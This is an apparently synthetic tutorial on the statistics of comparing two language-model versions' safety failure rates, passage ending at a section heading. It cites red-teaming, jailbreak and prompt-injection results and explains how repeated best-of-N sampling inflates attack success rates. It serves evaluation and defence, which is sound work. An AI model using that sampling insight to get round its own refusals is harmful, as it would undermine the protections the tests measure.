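# Power analysis for comparing the safety failure rates of two model versions

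## What power analysis is and how two model versions are compared

Power analysis is the calculation of how likely a planned study is to detect a difference of a given size. In a priori power analysis, which is done before collecting any data, the experimenter usually works in reverse, choosing a difference that matters and then calculating how many observations are needed to detect it. Researchers who study people use this to decide how many participants to recruit. A developer can use the same calculations to plan a test of whether a new version of a language model fails safety tests more or less often than the old one. The developer has to decide how many prompts to send, how many times to send each, and how many red-teamers (people or programs that try to make a model misbehave) to use.

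### From prompts to a release decision

Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the routine. The laboratory gives the model a set of adversarial prompts, scores the responses for harmfulness, and compares the result with an earlier version's or with a fixed threshold. It then presents the result in a safety report as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

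An evaluator sends prompts to the old version, A, and the new version, B. The prompts might be requests for help with fraud, worded in many different ways. A run is one response to one prompt, from a version with no memory of earlier responses. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the response is unsafe by a stated criterion. Each version's observed failure rate is its number of unsafe responses divided by its number of runs. Someone then has to decide what the two rates mean for the release.

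Sometimes the difference between two versions is clear. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts built to get around a model's refusals, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other comparisons are less clear. Anthropic ran its standard set of safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and called the results "mixed" compared with those of Claude Mythos 5. When results are mixed, a reader wants to know which differences would appear again if the tests were repeated.

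An observed failure rate is only an estimate of the true failure rate, which is the probability that a single response to a prompt drawn from the intended population is unsafe. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and safety prompts can be treated the same way. A second draw would give a somewhat different rate. A second run of the same prompts might too, since model outputs are usually partly random. Kaur points out that the rate also changes with the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling, even when the model stays the same. A fair comparison therefore holds all of these fixed and varies only the model version.

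### Four failures against two

Suppose A's true failure rate is 4 percent and B's is 2 percent, as the developer hopes. The evaluator gives each version its own 100 prompts and runs each prompt once. On average, A will fail four times and B twice.

Actual counts scatter around those averages. For n prompts and a failure rate p, the standard deviation of the count is √(n × p × (1 − p)). That is √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 1.96 failures for A and √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.40 for B. The squares of these standard deviations add, so the gap between the counts has a standard deviation of √(3.84 + 1.96) = 2.41 failures, which is larger than the gap of 2 that the evaluator hopes to see.

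The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each failure count. A has a 23 percent chance of failing no more than twice, and B has a 32 percent chance of failing at least three times. B fails more often than A in 14 percent of such studies and equally often in another 12 percent. B therefore looks no safer than A in more than one study in four, even though its true failure rate is half of A's.

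An evaluator can just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer a difference between two equally safe versions. If two versions both have a failure rate of 3 percent and each is tested on 100 prompts, their failure counts will differ by two or more in 52 percent of studies. A result of four failures against two is therefore weak evidence that one version is safer.

### Two errors and five quantities

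The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same failure rate. The evaluator rejects it when the observed gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. In doing so, the evaluator may raise a false alarm (a Type I error) by declaring a difference that doesn't exist. If the evaluator doesn't reject it, they may miss a real difference (a Type II error).

The significance level is the accepted probability of a false alarm, usually 5 percent. Power is the probability that the study detects a true difference of a stated size, and evaluators usually plan for 80 percent. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a given design detects with the planned power.

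A single equation ties these together. The standard error of the gap is its standard deviation over imagined repeats of the whole study. At the 5 percent level, the evaluator declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, because chance alone goes that far in only 5 percent of studies. Now let the true difference be exactly 1.96 standard errors. Half of all studies would land above the line and half below, so power would be 50 percent. To bring 80 percent of them over the line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

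true difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(variability ÷ prompts per version)

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The variability is the sum of the two versions' variances for a single outcome: 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.058. Any four of the equation's five quantities determine the fifth. The calculation below applies the equation to the running example with 100 prompts per version.

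- **Difference.** The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 6.7 points. A fails on only 4 percent of prompts, so no improvement of that size is possible. Even a B that never failed would produce a significant result in only 57 percent of studies.
- **Power.** The true gap of 2 points is 0.83 standard errors. The equation then gives a power of about 13 percent, and an exact count over all pairs of outcomes gives 11 percent, since the equation is only approximate when failures are this few.
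- **Significance level.** To reach 80 percent power the evaluator would have to lower the line to about zero and announce a difference whenever the counts differed at all. Two identical versions with a failure rate of 3 percent would then set off a false alarm in 83 percent of studies.
- **Variability.** It would have to shrink to about an eleventh of its value. Sending both versions the same prompts, or running each prompt several times, removes some of it, though seldom that much.

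Researchers usually use power analysis to solve for the fifth quantity, the number of prompts. The detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the difference takes four times as many prompts.

In OpenAI's cyber figures, by contrast, the difference is large enough to detect without a power analysis. If every request that the model did not refuse counts as a failure, the two failure rates are 8.5 and 41 percent. With 100 prompts per version, a gap that wide would be nearly six standard errors. A power analysis is needed when both versions are already fairly safe and their failure rates differ by only a percentage point or two.

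### Where the method came from

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the theory of the two errors around 1930. According to Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine, they named the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis the power of a test. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that a test could show whether any one hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would ensure that, in the long run, "we shall not be too often wrong".

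They did not say how to weigh the two errors against each other. They recalled a problem of Laplace's, about how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. In their view, mathematics can show how to control both risks, but the investigator has to choose the balance between them. A safety evaluator faces the same choice, because a false alarm in B's favour credits the new version with an improvement it lacks, while a missed difference when B is worse lets a regression go undetected.

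They also showed that two tests with the same false-alarm rate can differ in how often they miss a real difference. In one of their examples, with five observations and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the better test missed a doubling of the standard deviation 42 percent of the time, while another test missed it 49 percent of the time.

It took a psychologist, Jacob Cohen of New York University, to make a planning tool of this. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, looked back on a review he had made of the 1960 volume of a leading psychology journal. The mean power to detect effects of medium size was 0.48, about the odds of a coin toss. He published a handbook in 1969 to put this right, and the 80 percent convention is his. Much lower power would miss too much, he reasoned, and much higher power would demand larger samples than most investigators can afford. Set beside a 5 percent significance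 level, it makes a missed difference four times as likely as a false alarm. That ratio is a judgement about behavioural research, and a safety evaluator has no obligation to share it. (Cohen counts four linked quantities and not five, because his effect sizes already have the variability built in.)

Cohen's handbook changed research practice less than he had hoped. He cites a follow-up review of the 1984 volume of a successor journal, which found that only two of 54 articles mentioned power. In seven studies, the researchers took a non-significant result as confirmation that there was no effect, even though their median chance of detecting a medium-sized effect was 0.25. A developer makes the same mistake by concluding from a non-significant difference between two model versions that the new version has not regressed.

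Decades later, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied power analysis to language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which examined the accuracy tests researchers then used to rank models. For one of these tests, SST-2, which had 1,821 examples, they estimated that a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.02 points for a study to have 80 percent power. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of all the claimed improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power. Those models and tests are now outdated, but significant results from underpowered studies still tend to exaggerate the true effect, as the paper warned. In the running example, with 100 prompts per version, the smallest difference that passes the standard test for two proportions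 is four failures against none, which is twice the true difference. If B fails twice, A has to fail nine times for the difference to be significant.

Miller, at Anthropic, applied the method to present-day model evaluation, with a formula that an evaluator can solve for either the number of questions or the minimum detectable difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarizes the work in plain language and concludes that a test with too few questions may not be worth running on a particular pair of models.

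Researchers have been slow to adopt statistical methods for comparing models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so this figure is only indirect evidence about the release reports of 2026. Arawjo (2026) still cites it as the state of practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, though he notes that the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now ask for confidence intervals in proposed guidelines. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on his blog statsforevals, he complains that when AI laboratories draw error bars, they mostly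 draw one standard error either way, which has only about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value.

Even a large test set does not guarantee a statistically significant difference between two models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. The analysis used only overall scores, and question-by-question data might have shown some of those three gaps to be significant.

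### Fixed prompts and adaptive red-teamers

Failure counts come from two different kinds of trial. In a fixed-prompt trial, a program sends a list of prompts, set in advance, to both versions and stores the responses. Each run starts from a blank context, so earlier prompts don't affect later responses, and the evaluator could shuffle the list without changing any prompt's chance of producing a failure.

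In a red-team trial, the attacker reads each response and uses it to decide what to try next. The attacker can be a person or an automated system that keeps a record of what has worked. One try at making a version fail is an attempt, and a series of attempts in which each may draw on the earlier ones is a campaign. A good campaign can provide as much evidence as a great many fixed prompts. In an illustrative case from Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, where the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model on one in 2,000. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

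Because red-teamers adapt, their attempts are not interchangeable. A red-teamer who attacks version A and then version B can reuse the tricks that worked on A, which may make B look less safe than it is. Fatigue may make B look safer. Fifty attempts by one person are also not fifty independent observations, since they share that person's skill and habits. Order and practice therefore matter mainly in red-team trials. Order can affect a fixed-prompt trial only through an outside change, such as someone updating the judge after A's runs and before B's.

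Some evaluations combine the two. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from production and from adversarial human red-teaming. An evaluator who runs the same list of red-teamers' old prompts on both versions can plan the comparison as a fixed-prompt trial.

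## Choosing the failure rate to measure and the difference worth detecting

Before calculating a sample size, an evaluator has to specify which failure rate to estimate and how large a difference between the versions would matter for the release.

### What makes two failure rates comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when it makes sense to compare attack success rates, which are failure rates from the attacker's point of view. They distinguish the estimate, the number an evaluator observes, from the estimand, the quantity it stands for. Two estimates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable and each measurement is valid. If a drug trial reported three-year survival on the standard treatment and two-year survival on the new one, enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison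 would still be meaningless.

The failure rate that a safety test estimates depends on the population of prompts, the criterion for an unsafe response, the model's settings, and the rule for combining several runs of one prompt. All four have to be the same for A and B.

A set of prompts can poorly represent the harm it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A version that answers such prompts gets a higher failure rate without being any less safe.

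The evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about only the list of prompts tested or all prompts like them. A release decision usually concerns the wider population. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, calls accuracy on the list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". A difference between two models can be statistically significant for the list but not for the population, because the estimate for the population also includes uncertainty from which prompts were picked.

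Test settings can change which model version fails more often. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gives results for harmful single-turn requests with and without the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its consumer app. Without it, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33 percent of requests and the earlier Claude Opus 5 on 3.66 percent. With it, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47 percent and Opus 5 on 1.46 percent. Both comparisons are fair, but the first is relevant to programmers who build on the model without the app's prompt, and the second to people who use the app.

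The criterion matters just as much. Most of the gap without the system prompt came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively and counted many such answers as failures even when the model discouraged drug use. A narrower criterion would have given a smaller gap. The judge also has to be equally accurate on both versions, since making more mistakes on one can create a difference by itself.

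### One response or any of K

An evaluator who runs each prompt K times can report the share of all responses that were unsafe, or the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response. If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, it fails at least once in K runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that fails 1 percent of the time therefore has a 98 percent chance of failing at least once in 392 runs.

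The number 392 comes from a paper, re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that credited a new attack with an 89 percent success rate and an established one with 31 percent. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. The established attack used a single response per prompt. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of the 160 prompts mentioned above, unaltered, fifty times at a high randomness setting. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88 percent, though with a different judge.

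Some scoring rules become stricter as each prompt is evaluated more times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a rule under which an attack's success rate can drop sharply when the number of evaluations per prompt rises from one to ten, because prompts that succeeded by luck no longer count.

Developers' reports sometimes mix the two units. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The rate per prompt is 1.2 percent. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

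The choice of measure can decide which version looks safer. Suppose A fails every time on 4 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while B fails 2 percent of the time on every prompt. B's failure rate per response is half of A's. But if the measure is the share of prompts with at least one failure in three runs, A's rate is still 4 percent and B's is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent. With ten runs, B's rate rises to 18 percent.

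Real versions lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let each prompt have its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average failure rate is then α ÷ (α + β), and the share of prompts that fail at least once in K runs is

1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + K)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + K)]

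where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large K, the share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), so a version with a larger α gives way faster. The table applies the formula to an A whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts (α = 0.04, β = 0.96) and a B whose failures are spread thinly over many (α = 0.4, β = 19.6).

| Runs per prompt | A: prompts with at least one failure | B: prompts with at least one failure |
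|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 51.7% |

Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. Simple changes to the prompt's text succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth.

The ranking of two model versions can also depend on which failure rate is measured. In one of the coding tests in Anthropic's card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with some of the product's safeguards switched on. It succeeded in 18 percent of attempts against Opus 5 and 34 percent against Fable 5, but it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 39 against Fable 5. When nearly every scenario has at least one success in 200 attempts, counting those scenarios is hardly useful for distinguishing two versions.

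The right measure depends on who sends the prompts. An ordinary user reads one response, so the per-response rate suits ordinary use, and multiplying it by the number of responses gives the expected number of failures. An attacker can use a script to try repeatedly, so the any-of-K rate (the chance of at least one failure in K tries) is more informative for attacks, with K set to roughly the number of tries the service would allow before blocking the account. K also affects the size of the gap to detect. On a benchmark of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working), a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4 percent against Opus 5. Within fifteen attempts, the rates were 1.0 and 4.8 percent, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points.

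The running example uses the rate per response.

### Four ways to express the difference

The drop from 4 to 2 percent is an absolute difference of 2 percentage points. The risk ratio, one rate divided by the other, is 2. The odds ratio does the same with odds, where the odds are failures divided by non-failures: (0.04 ÷ 0.96) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 2.04. Cohen's h, from the same Jacob Cohen who turned power analysis into a planning tool, is the difference between the rates after an arcsine transformation:

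h = 2 × arcsin(√0.04) − 2 × arcsin(√0.02) = 0.12

Cohen chose the transformation because it makes the sampling error nearly the same at every rate, so two differences with the same h are about equally hard to detect. This makes h convenient for calculating sample sizes, but the table shows that h has little relation to harm.

| Failure rates compared | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
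|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | 2 | 2.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | 0.02 points | 2 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| 60% and 30% | 30 points | 2 | 3.50 | 0.61 |
| 50% and 44.1% | 5.9 points | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.12 |

Halving a 4 percent failure rate has the same h as trimming a 50 percent rate by about an eighth.

Cohen also suggested labels for researchers with no better basis for choosing an effect size: an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are close to useless for rare harms. Halving A's failure rate of 4 percent falls short of a small effect, which would require B to fail on only about 1 percent of prompts. A medium improvement is impossible, since a B that never failed would only reach an h of 0.40. If A failed on 1 percent of prompts, eliminating failures entirely would be a small effect. An evaluator who enters a small effect into a power calculator will therefore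 get a sample size that can detect only a drastic improvement.

The risk ratio has the opposite weakness, because it is 2 whether the failure rate falls from 4 to 2 percent or from 0.04 to 0.02 percent. Over a million responses, the first change prevents 20,000 failures and the second prevents 200. It is simplest to state the two rates themselves. All four measures can be calculated from them, and the sample-size calculation needs both anyway because the variability depends on them.

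### Deriving the difference from the decision

How small a difference is worth finding depends on what the developer will do with the answer. Suppose that users will send a million requests of the kind in the test before the next version replaces B. Each point off the failure rate then prevents 10,000 unsafe responses. Suppose also that an unsafe response does $50 of damage on average, counting harm to other people as well as the developer's own costs, and that moving to B costs $1 million in retesting, migration and delay. The move pays for itself once B prevents 20,000 failures:

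smallest difference of interest = cost of moving ÷ (requests × damage per failure)

= $1,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × $50) = 0.02, or 2 points

These inputs are invented, and real ones will be rough, but the formula shows how much each one matters. A difference of 0.2 points would be worth detecting if there were ten times as many requests, or if each failure did $500 of damage. Only requests that resemble the test prompts should be counted, and for adversarial prompts these may be a tiny part of all traffic.

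Severity is the hardest input to account for. A response that insults someone and a response that helps someone make a nerve agent should not count toward the same failure rate. Each class of harm needs its own smallest difference worth detecting, even if the calculation then shows that no feasible test could detect that difference for the worst class.

The losses from a wrong decision also determine how much evidence to demand. Kaur defines L as the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on half a percent, that takes 915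 prompts without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

### Why a pilot should not supply the difference

The difference found in a small pilot is a poor basis for planning the main study. Developers are more likely to go on to a main study when the pilot looks promising, so the pilots that lead to one tend to overstate the difference. In the running example, where the true gap is 2 points, B comes out ahead in 73 percent of pilots with 100 prompts per version, and the average gap in those pilots is 3.1 points.

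The mistake has a large effect because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the variability is unchanged, a study planned for a 3.1-point difference will use about 42 percent of the prompts needed to detect a 2-point difference. The main study's power is then about 45 percent instead of the planned 80 percent. In the remaining pilots, B shows no advantage, and the developer may abandon a study that was worth running.

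A pilot is still good for finding broken prompts, trying out the judge and getting a rough baseline rate for A. The baseline is rough because four failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 1.1 to 9.9 percent (the exact 95 percent interval). If the true rate is 9.9 percent, outcomes vary more, and detecting a 2-point drop takes 2.8 times as many prompts as it does at 4 percent. A 2-point drop from 1.1 percent is impossible. It makes sense to calculate the sample size for several baselines within that range.

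### Baseline rates in published system cards

Earlier evaluations of similar models are another source of failure rates. The table gives rates from Anthropic's September card. For the test of malicious computer tasks, it counts every task that the model did not refuse as a failure. The prompt-injection rows are for the versions with extended thinking on and the special defences against injection off.

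| Test | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 (same underlying model) | Opus 5 | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single-turn requests, no system prompt | 5.33% | 3.66% | not given with the rates |
| Malicious computer tasks | 14.29% | 6.25% | 112 tasks |
| Prompt injection in a web browser | 2.64% | 2.09% | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Prompt injection in computer use, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.18% | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each |

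A baseline of 4 percent is realistic for the first of these tests but very unrealistic for the last. The highest rate in the table is about 200 times the lowest, so a baseline from one kind of test can't be assumed to apply to another.

The first row gives no denominator, which makes planning harder. Anthropic reports margins of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1's rate and ±0.16 points for Opus 5's. If these are 95 percent intervals over independent responses, they imply about 3,600 responses for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Anthropic may have run Opus 5 that much more often, or it may have calculated the margins another way. Developers usually leave out such counts. In nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

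Published baselines also go out of date. Anthropic notes that results for older models differ from card to card because it keeps updating its evaluations. An evaluator can use A's published rate for planning, but should rerun A alongside B for the comparison.

### Testing for a difference, an improvement or non-inferiority

The smallest difference of interest has to be part of a hypothesis, and the right hypothesis depends on what the developer wants to claim.

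A test for any difference can show that B is safer or less safe than A, so it suits a developer who would act on either result. A test for improvement starts from the hypothesis that B is no better than A. It needs about a fifth fewer prompts at the same significance level because it tests only whether B is safer, but it cannot show that B is worse. It is the natural choice when the developer wants to advertise B as safer or justify paying for the added safety.

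Often, though, developers want B for other reasons, such as speed or better code, and the safety question is whether B is less safe than A. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that B is worse than A by at least a margin fixed beforehand, and B passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A false positive in this test means passing a version that is worse by the margin or more, so the significance level limits the chance of the mistake that safety evaluators fear most. Such a test can need far more prompts than a test for a large improvement, since a tolerable margin is usually small.

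A difference within the margin of error can still be an unacceptable regression. In multi-turn child safety conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84 percent of the time (± 6) and Mythos 5 89 percent (± 5). Anthropic describes these results as within the margin of error. If the margins are 95 percent intervals from independent samples, the difference is 5 points ± 7.8, so Fable 5.1 could be almost 13 points worse. That result would fail a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the same phrase about election integrity, where the new model scored slightly below Opus 5. A small enough study will put almost any regression inside its margin of error. A non-inferiority margin should instead depend on how much extra harm is acceptable, whatever the sample size.

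An evaluator can start justifying a margin with the same arithmetic as before. If B's other advantages are worth $500,000 over the million requests, they would offset 10,000 extra failures at $50 each, which is 1 point. The margin should be no larger than that, and there is a good case for setting it well below, because the people harmed by the extra failures are often not the ones who benefit from the faster model. The margin should also be small relative to the baseline failure rate. A 1-point margin allows up to a quarter more failures if A's rate is 4 percent, but it allows failures to triple if A's rate is 0.5 percent. The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing any results, as Kaur asks of the minimum detectable difference, because one can always find a margin that a finished study satisfies.

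Even with a well-chosen margin, small increases in the failure rate can add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Five releases in a row could each be 0.9 points worse, each pass a test with a 1-point margin, and together take the failure rate from 4 to 8.5 percent. Clinical trials have the same problem when each new drug is compared only with the last one approved. A developer can guard against this by also testing every new release against one fixed older version.

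## Calculating how many prompts are needed when each is run once

Once the evaluator has chosen two failure rates, they can calculate the number of prompts by setting the true difference equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. The calculations below assume that each prompt runs once and that the prompts are independent. Repeated runs and families of similar prompts change the numbers.

### Separate prompts for each version

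Score a response as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. When A and B get separate prompts, the variability in that equation is the sum of the variances of their scores, pA × (1 − pA) + pB × (1 − pB). Squaring both sides and solving for n, the number of prompts per version, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA × (1 − pA) + pB × (1 − pB)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

For failure rates of 4 and 2 percent, n = 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004 = 1,138 prompts per version.

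Many textbooks and programs use a slightly more careful formula. The evaluator draws the line for significance by supposing that the two versions are equally safe, so the 1.96 belongs with a standard error based on the average of the two rates, p̄:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(pA × (1 − pA) + pB × (1 − pB))]² ÷ (pA − pB)²

This gives 1,141. The choice of formula rarely matters much. In *artbin*, Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023) recalculated the sample size for a trial of a drug for heart-attack patients, planned at 90 percent power to detect a fall in deaths from 10 to 5 percent. The simple formula gave 578 patients per group and the careful one gave 582.

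The evaluator needs about 1,140 prompts per version, or 2,280 responses in total, and can expect about 46 failures from A and 23 from B. Raising the power to 90 percent takes about 1,520 prompts per version. At 80 percent power, a one-sided test for improvement takes only about 900 per version. However, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, treat two-sided tests as the default and ask researchers to justify one-sided tests explicitly.

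Safety studies are usually smaller than this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the typical size at 100 to 500 examples. With 500 prompts per version, an evaluator would detect the drop from 4 to 2 percent only 46 percent of the time. The same paper used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task. It states that this sample size can reveal only differences of about 28 percentage points or more when attacks succeed about half the time.

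### How the number grows as failures become rarer

The table applies the simple formula to a new version that halves the failure rate, at 5 percent two-sided significance and 80 percent power.

| Failure rates of A and B | Prompts per version | Expected failures, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 | 44 and 22 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,050 | 47 and 24 |
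| 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,900 | 47 and 24 |

The number of prompts needed grows about tenfold each time the failure rates fall tenfold, but the expected number of failures barely changes. When failures are rare, the variance of a score is nearly equal to the failure rate, and the formula for detecting a halving simplifies to roughly n = 47 ÷ pA. An evaluator who wants to confirm that B halves A's failure rate should therefore plan to run enough prompts to expect nearly 50 failures from A.

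A gap of a fixed number of points gets easier to detect as the failure rates fall. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* reports that detecting a 2-point gain in accuracy takes 9,806 questions when the baseline accuracy is 50 percent and 1,506 when it is 95 percent.

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites, assuming that the old version fails on 1 percent of prompts and the new one on 0.5 percent. Reaching 80 percent power then requires 4,670 prompts per version in a two-sided test or 3,679 in a one-sided test. None of the eight suites has that many prompts. In simulations of the one-sided test, power ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Two of the best-known adversarial suites, HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520), had 18.7 and 22.6 percent power.

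Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same pair of failure rates for all of them. If the old version fails on 8 percent of prompts instead, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for unnecessary refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 2,100 questions are only a subset of SafetyBench. *Safety Game* (2025) used all 11,435, enough to detect the assumed difference almost certainly. So the calculation shows that a few hundred prompts are too few to distinguish two fairly safe versions, but it does not rank the suites.

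### Giving both versions the same prompts

Kaur also assumes that the two versions' results are independent. A developer who has both versions can instead send them the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt (a paired design). Some prompts are harder to refuse safely than others, and pairing prevents one version from getting more of the hard ones by chance. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the two versions' scores, and calls this a "free" reduction because the same questions tend to be difficult for different models.

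Each shared prompt has one of four outcomes. Suppose that in the running example they occur at these rates:

| | B fails | B is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 1.04% | 2.96% |
| **A is safe** | 0.96% | 95.04% |

A fails on 4 percent of prompts in total and B on 2 percent, as before. Only the 3.92 percent of prompts on which exactly one version fails provide evidence about which is safer.

The usual test for such data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the two versions are equally safe, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, equally likely to go against A or against B. Let b be the number of prompts on which A alone fails and c the number on which B alone fails. The test statistic is

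z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and the evaluator declares a difference when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

To plan the study, the evaluator needs the disagreement rate d as well as the true gap δ. Sabr Research gives the formula:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

With d = 0.0392 and δ = 0.02, n is about 767 shared prompts. Running each prompt once on both versions produces about 1,534 responses, a third fewer than the unpaired design needs.

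The result then depends on about 30 of the 767 prompts, the ones where the two versions disagree. The evaluator can expect only A to fail on 23 of these and only B to fail on 7. With exactly 30 disagreements, the split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant. If three prompts went the other way, a significant 23 to 7 would become an inconclusive 20 to 10.

Pairing saves more prompts when the two versions' failures overlap more. In each row of the next table, A fails on 4 percent of prompts and B on 2 percent.

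| Overlap of failures | Both fail | Disagreement rate | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than by chance | 0.08% | 5.84% | 1,144 |
| Partial, as above | 1.04% | 3.92% | 767 |
| B fails only where A also fails | 2.00% | 2.00% | 391 |

If the two versions' failures overlap no more than expected by chance, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed. The minimum detectable difference also depends on both the disagreement rate, d, and the number of prompts, n. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, approximates it as 2.80 × √(d ÷ n). In that audit, a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that seldom disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between two that disagreed more often, with the same number of questions.

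The disagreement rate is hard to know in advance. The evaluator can't calculate it from two published failure rates, because they don't show whether the versions failed on the same prompts. The evaluator can estimate it from an earlier pair of versions or a pilot, or use the unpaired sample size if neither is available. That sample size is nearly always large enough, since it would be too small only if the versions tended to fail on different prompts.

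*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared language models with and without an added safety layer, and its sample size calculation makes an unstated assumption about overlap. The plan was to use 197 conversations per model, based on McNemar's test, an effect of h = 0.20 (Cohen's measure), a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. That number is 7.85 ÷ 0.20², rounded up, and the formula does not include the disagreement rate. It is about right if the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, the study needs about twice as many conversations.

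### Showing that the new version is not worse

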